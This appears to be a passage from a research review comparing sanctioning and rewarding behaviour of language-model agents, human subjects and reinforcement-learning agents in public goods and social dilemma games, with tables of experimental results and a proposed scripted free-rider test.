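The Erfurt ratio is not typical of all human experiments. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) put 144 students in Indiana into groups of four. Each student had six tokens a round, and every contributed token returned half its value to each member. After ten ordinary rounds, they played ten more in which some groups could spend six extra tokens on fines, some on rewards, some on either and some on neither. Each token spent on a fine removed only one token from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward added one. The students knew which round was the last.

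| Option in the last ten rounds | Average contribution (of 6) | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Fines | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Rewards | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Students who had both options used about 0.27 fine tokens per reward token, well within the models' range. In six further groups, whose instructions avoided the words "sanction" and "reward", the ratio was about 0.61. The most obvious reason for the gap with Erfurt is that fines there removed three times as much for the same price, although group sizes and the choice of institution also differed. The comparison gives some support to the doubt about deterrence, because the models had fines as strong as Erfurt's but used them about as sparingly as the Indiana students used weak ones.

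In the Indiana groups that had only rewards, students spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards at first and 3% in the last round, and contributions fell sharply over the last four rounds. Spending on fines fell less, from 31% to 16%. The models weren't told which round would be the last, so this weakness of rewards was unlikely to appear in their games.

Rewards worked much better in a Harvard experiment reported in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), in which 192 people played 50 rounds in groups of four. Players kept the same identities and did not know when the game would end. Rewards sustained contributions as well as fines did, and groups with rewards earned more. Over time people rewarded more and fined less. When both were available, groups that were more likely to reward good contributors contributed more, but groups that were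 more likely to fine low contributors did not. However, the rewards in this experiment created extra income, while those in Erfurt and in the language-model version only transferred tokens between players. Players in those two experiments also could not build a relationship with a particular partner.

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, let groups of four choose their own rules before playing ten rounds. Members could pay a small fee to vote for fines, rewards or neither, and the vote had to be unanimous. When each sanction cost 1 token and changed the target's earnings by 3, 17 of 20 groups ended up with rewards, three with neither and none with fines. Rewards were a sensible choice, because in other groups, where the researchers imposed the same rules, people contributed about as much with rewards (11.2 of 20 tokens) as with fines (12.1) but earned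 more with rewards (29.4 tokens a round, compared with 24.8).

When each sanction changed earnings by only 1 token, 25 of 40 groups ended up with neither rewards nor fines, ten with rewards and five with fines. The groups with fines contributed 16.1 tokens on average, compared with 8.5 in the groups with rewards. This large difference comes from very few groups, and one of the five with fines got them by a random draw because nobody had voted.

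People may also need experience before they choose fines. In a second Erfurt experiment, Gürerk had 168 students choose between a sanction-free group and a group with either only rewards or only fines. In the first round, 76% of those offered the group with rewards chose it, but only 31% of those offered the group with fines did. Contributions in the reward groups later fell to low levels, while the groups with fines did as well as the original sanctioning institution. New participants who saw the results of earlier games were less reluctant to join the group with fines. The language models had no such record, and most of the conventional ones were cooperating anyway, so they had little opportunity to see rewards fail.

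### Why few fines can mean a strong threat

The number of fines in a game depends on how often someone breaks the group's norm and on how likely the others are to fine them for it. Only the second reflects willingness to punish. If nobody free-rides, a group that would fine every free-rider records no fines, just like a group that would let free-riders off.

This change occurred in the Erfurt experiment. Fines destroyed about 9.5 tokens per member of the sanctioning institution in the first round and only a small fraction of a token in the last, when contributions were nearly complete. The fines in the last round alone would suggest that people hardly care about enforcement.

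Sutter and colleagues found something similar in their experiment. With the weaker sanctions, members of groups that adopted fines by vote used them in 10% of possible cases. When the researchers imposed fines, members used them in 15% of cases and contributed only 8.8 tokens. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, also found that peer sanctions worked without much costly punishment when people could move between groups and agree on what counted as proper conduct.

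Sefton and colleagues point out that a successful threat costs nothing because it doesn't have to be carried out, but people who contribute because they expect a reward have to be given one. A cooperative group that relies on both should therefore show many rewards and few fines, as Llama's groups did.

This doesn't explain the whole gap between models and people, though. In Erfurt, people used both fines and rewards less as the game went on, and the ratio between them stayed fairly stable even when few free-riders were left. Fines were followed by higher contributions in the next round, while rewards had no reliable effect. Gürerk suggests that some people took a reward as a sign that they had given more than others expected and could give less.

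### A test with a scripted free-rider

Researchers could test whether models would punish a free-rider by putting one in the group. The group's seven players would all be under the sanctioning rules, with no choice of institution. For the first three rounds, a program would control one player and keep all 20 tokens each time. The other six would be model agents, free to fine that player, reward one another or do nothing.

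The researchers should first measure which agents pay for fines, and whether together they spend the six fine tokens that make free-riding unprofitable. They should also record whether the other agents stop rewarding the free-rider, which also punishes it but destroys nothing.

In round four, the model would take over the free-rider's place, with a history listing the free-rider's past contributions and any fines. If the model then contributed, it might be responding to the fines or following the others' example. To separate the two, the program could cancel the fines in half of the games and leave them out of every player's history. The difference in contributions between the two halves would be the effect of the fines.

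Two variations would show why the agents punish. In the first, the program would contribute everything instead of nothing. If the agents still fined it, they would not be enforcing cooperation. In the second, the prompt would announce that the current round was the last, when a fine can no longer improve anyone's later behavior. An agent that fines purely to deter should then stop. But the Indiana students who could only fine still spent 16% of their extra tokens on fines in the final round. A model that kept fining would therefore be acting like many people, who punish partly in response to unfairness.

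The models' written reasons are weaker evidence. Several agents explained deterrence correctly. For example, a Llama agent in round 13 called the unused power to sanction "a crucial tool" for dealing with any future free-riding. But Llama contributed just as much when fines were too weak to matter, so its understanding of deterrence probably isn't why its groups kept cooperating.

### Other possible causes

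The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents had few free-riders to punish, and the existing results test this indirectly. In the main games, no conventional model free-rode in the strict sense of contributing five tokens or fewer. GPT-4o-mini agents still issued 0.5 fines per reward, and o3-mini agents at the medium setting issued 0.71, also without any free-riders. In the single game with o1-preview, about half of the contributions were free-riding, yet the agents issued only 0.08 fines per reward, although many of those free-riders were outside the sanctioning institution, where nobody could fine them. The number of free-riders may matter, but it doesn't predict the ratio of fines to rewards well.

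Reshuffled identities are a less likely cause, because identities were also reshuffled for the people in Erfurt and Indiana, whose ratios were 1.66 and 0.27. The Harvard results suggest that lasting identities would make rewards more common, which would widen the gap with Erfurt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test a version with fixed labels.

However, the models may have misunderstood what anonymity meant. When agents in the cooperative groups explained their fines and rewards, 31% of their texts mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, compared with 6% when they explained their choice of institution. Agents could not see who had fined them or recognise that player in the next round, so they had little reason to worry about revenge. A simple test would be to state this plainly in the prompt and count the fines again.

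Developers train models to be considerate and to avoid hurting people. This could also make models reluctant to fine, because a fine is the only move in this game that directly hurts another player. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test this either. A general reluctance is hard to reconcile with two other studies. In Li and Shirado's, GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 trials to punish someone who had harmed a stranger, and in Bin Tareaf's, small models typically bought fines in almost every run. Teo tested different names for the fine but measured contributions, so the results can't show whether a harsh name makes models less willing to fine. A direct test would compare the same model before and after it is trained to avoid harm, with a scripted free-rider in the group so that both versions have someone to punish.

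## Comparison with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness and punishment before they play. Older research used small neural networks that were trained on no text and learned games by trial and error. In social dilemmas, these agents usually ended up free-riding. In the experiments described here, they kept paying to fine others only when the researchers rewarded them for it or gave them a built-in motive to punish.

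Researchers have since trained language models with reinforcement learning too. Models trained to maximize their own scores in two-player dilemmas learned greedy strategies, while models trained to maximize a team's total score learned to share the work. None of these experiments measured fining, so it is unknown whether this training would make language models better or worse at enforcement.

### Why fining dies out

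In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, several neural networks play the same game repeatedly. After each batch of play, an algorithm adjusts each network's weights to make actions that brought more reward than expected more likely. The learners are independent if the algorithm adjusts each network based only on that network's own reward and treats the other players as part of the environment.

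In the game with seven players and a factor of 1.6, an agent that by chance gives one token less earns 0.77 more in that round, whatever the others do, so the algorithm soon makes low contributions more likely. The other six lose 1.37 tokens between them, but that loss doesn't affect how the agent adjusts its behavior. Contributing could still pay if the others responded with contributions of their own. At the start, though, the agents play more or less at random without responding to each other, and all seven can learn to keep their tokens before any of them learns to reciprocate.

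Fining is harder still to learn. The agent that fines loses a token at once, and gains 4.6 tokens a round only if the free-rider starts contributing. A free-rider that doesn't yet react to fines will change only after the algorithm has adjusted its weights, perhaps many games later. By then the algorithm has already treated the fine as a loss, based on the rewards that followed it in the same game. The later gain is also shared with agents that didn't fine, so second-order free-riding spreads without any agent reasoning about it. Untrained agents also fine at random, so early fines hit contributors too and do little to teach any agent to contribute.

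### Paying agents to punish

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested two refund levels to see how much it takes to sustain punishment. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the version, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), a player in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but the punisher received a refund if the target had just defected. Punishing a defector led to a net loss of 3 points with a 7-point refund and a net gain of 2 with a 12-point refund.

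All populations learned to punish and cooperate when the payment was larger, but none learned to do either when it was smaller. In half of the versions, agents also chose their partners by reputation, and punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, but this benefit didn't make up for a loss of 3 points.

Punishment took a long time to raise cooperation, even when it was profitable. Under direct punishment, agents at first punished many cooperators. They began to target defectors after about episode 140, and cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350, after about 3,500 rounds. Defectors then became rare, agents punished less because they could earn little from it, and cooperation levelled off. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, but total earnings were lower because agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

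Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also rewarded agents for punishing others in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020; a later version appeared in *PNAS* in 2022). Groups of eight agents gathered berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate it and cut the value of later berries from 4 points to 1. Agents left to themselves never learned which colour was poisonous.

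In other groups, eating the poisonous berry changed the agent's colour as the others saw it. An agent lost 20 points for firing a punishing beam, and any agent it hit lost 35. If the target had changed colour, the agent that fired also gained 35, for a net gain of 15. These agents first became good at hitting rule-breakers and only then learned to avoid the berry, since eating it carried little risk of punishment until others enforced the rule.

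Surprisingly, groups with an additional "silly" rule that banned a harmless berry avoided the poison more successfully than groups with the useful rule alone, probably because the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing. They also didn't relapse into hitting unmarked agents, as some of the other groups did. However, they earned more in total only in the middle of training, and the environment supplied both rules. The game also isn't a public goods problem, because the berries regrow quickly and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule, but not that enforcement overcomes free-riding.

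### Envy, guilt and the group's disapproval

A motive to punish can also be part of the agent. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built on an economic model in which people dislike unequal earnings. If r_i is what player i earns, the player's satisfaction is

U_i = r_i − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0).

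The number a measures envy, or how much the player minds earning less than others, and b measures guilt about earning more. The researchers adapted this to games where rewards arrive at different times by comparing players' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count less.

Groups of five agents played two games on a grid, where every apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, a commons game, apples grow back more slowly where few are left and do not grow back where none are left. An agent that fined another lost 1 point, and the fined agent lost 50. Ordinary independent learners did badly in both games.

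Envy can make fining another player immediately worthwhile, even if the target never behaves better. The strongest results came with the envy weight a set to 5. In a group of five, each point by which another player is ahead then counts as a loss of 1.25. Taking 50 points from a player who is at least 50 ahead therefore reduces the envious agent's loss by 62.5. In return, the agent gives up 1 point to impose the fine and loses up to 5 more by falling further behind the other four. This calculation leaves out the fading totals.

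In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, although the group lost a great deal to fines. When the researchers delayed the envy, the benefit disappeared, which supports the account of why fining is hard to learn. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. A fined agent in Harvest only has to stop what it is doing, whereas in Cleanup it has to discover that it should clean. Guilt worked better there. Groups of five guilty agents ended up with two that cleaned regularly, without needing fines.

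The reason for the failure in Cleanup doesn't apply to language models, which don't have to discover how to contribute because the prompt explains how. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against fines in public goods games than Cleanup's closer similarity to the token games suggests.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motive to punish whatever their group punishes. Each agent had a second network, trained on a public record of all sanctions, that predicted whether the group would disapprove of what the agent was seeing. The agent received a small internal bonus for zapping another player when the network predicted disapproval, and an internal penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

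The two test games required agents to agree on which berries to plant or which kind of pollution to clean. Groups with the added motive earned more than ordinary learners in both games because they targeted punishment better, not because they punished less. But they reinforced whatever they happened to punish early on, and some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. The researchers also had to stop training the prediction network partway through, or the gains faded, possibly because once a behaviour disappears, the network gets no new examples of it and can no longer predict how the group would treat it.

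These agents learned from every sanction in the group. Language models seem to be much worse at this. *NormGym* (2026) finds that when they interact with a community whose norms are unfamiliar, they learn from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow the rules. Training helped somewhat overall but barely improved learning from others. If the same is true of contributions, only the fined agent would learn from a fine, and a group would have to fine each free-rider.

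### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model might be less likely to learn to free-ride because it starts out more cooperative than an untrained network. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with several model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They trained two copies of a model against each other and rewarded each copy for its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for constant defection and fell to that level. In a bargaining game where a set of coins was worth ten times as much to one player as to the other, the trained agents told each other honestly who valued the coins more, but then both claimed all of them.

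Training on the two players' combined points raised average earnings in the bargaining game from 27.5 to 49.9 points a round. But agents trained this way earned only 17.5 against a greedy partner, which took 50.6.

Piche and colleagues propose changing the adjustment itself. Their algorithm favours actions that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. Most of the resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against greedy players, though two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. A new learner trained against one of these agents found that cooperating earned the highest reward, whereas the same kind of learner trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. As in the donor game, a player can retaliate without imposing a costly fine, so the result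 may not extend to larger groups with a shared pot.

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, come closest to public goods and commons games. They trained groups of seven small language models on versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of Qwen3-4B went from no apples to about 93 per game. The untrained model tried to clean in 95.8% of its actions but never turned to face the dirt, so its failure was not due to selfishness. After training, three agents cleaned and ate nothing while three others ate. In Harvest, untrained agents stripped all six apple patches by about step 200, whereas trained agents kept about 2.5 patches alive until the game ended at step 400.

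Training raised contributions and restraint, but every agent received the team's total as its reward. A cleaner earned as much as an eater, so no agent had a reason to free-ride. Hughes and colleagues avoided a shared reward in 2018 partly because it removes the conflict they wanted to study.

*Kant-Q* (2026) removes the conflict differently, by learning a single action for all agents to take. It uses a simple learner without a language model on the GovSim fishery, which many language models have also played. After a million training steps, each of the five agents caught 120 tons in 12 months, the sustainable rate of ten tons a month. A million steps equal more than 80,000 full games, while a language model plays its first game without practice.

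Ordinary training, which has nothing to do with these games, also affects contributions. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared three stages of seven small open models: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds and could see the last 40. These are the average contribution rates in the public goods game:

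| Return on each contributed token | Pretrained only | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.6 | 58.6% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

Most of the drop in giving comes with the example answers, before any reinforcement learning. The pretrained models gave almost the same amount whether a token returned 0.8 or 0.4, so their giving may have reflected indifference to the payoffs more than generosity.

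### Point by point

| | Language-model agents | Agents trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tendency to sanction | Pretraining, later training and the prompt | Reward, including any bonus for punishing |
| What changes with experience | The history in the prompt | The network's weights |
| Rounds before punishment raises cooperation | Fewer than five in the games of Zheng and colleagues | About 3,500 under direct punishment in the games of Dasgupta and Musolesi |
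| Who covers the cost of a fine | The agent that imposes it | Often the program, through a bonus |

The row on rounds is too favorable to language models because it leaves out everything they learned about punishment from text. That learning seems to lead them to punish, as envy does in the 2018 agents. Most of Bin Tareaf's small models paid to fine others without any refund, a habit that independent learners would probably have unlearned.

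But a language model's habits also go uncorrected. The berry-gathering agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked players, because they lost points by doing it. A language model that fines generous members also loses tokens, but it doesn't carry the lesson over to its next game. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about their fishing villages, where learning through the prompt alone kept behaviour close to each group's starting norm. Selection of the kind used in *CoopEval*, or over generations of written strategies, favours high scores but doesn't change the models' weights.

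Direct comparisons of how much the agents fined, or how much good it did, make little sense when the prices differ this much:

| Rules | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Paid back to the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfurt and most of its language-model versions | 1 | 3 | Nothing |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 | 50 | Nothing |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 10 | 3 | 7 or 12, if the target defected |
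| Köster and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 35, if the target broke a rule |

The time scales also differ. Each step on a grid is a single movement, and an agent may need dozens to reach the river and clean it, whereas a language model contributes by stating a number.

Two findings hold for both kinds of agent. Training an agent on its own score tends to make it greedy, even when it starts as a cooperative language model. Enforcement is also more dependable when the punisher doesn't bear the cost, whether a program pays a bonus, as in the older experiments, or collects the penalty itself, as it did for the language models that passed laws. The learning account predicts that language models trained on their own scores in the Erfurt game would soon stop paying to fine others, and that contributions would fall too.
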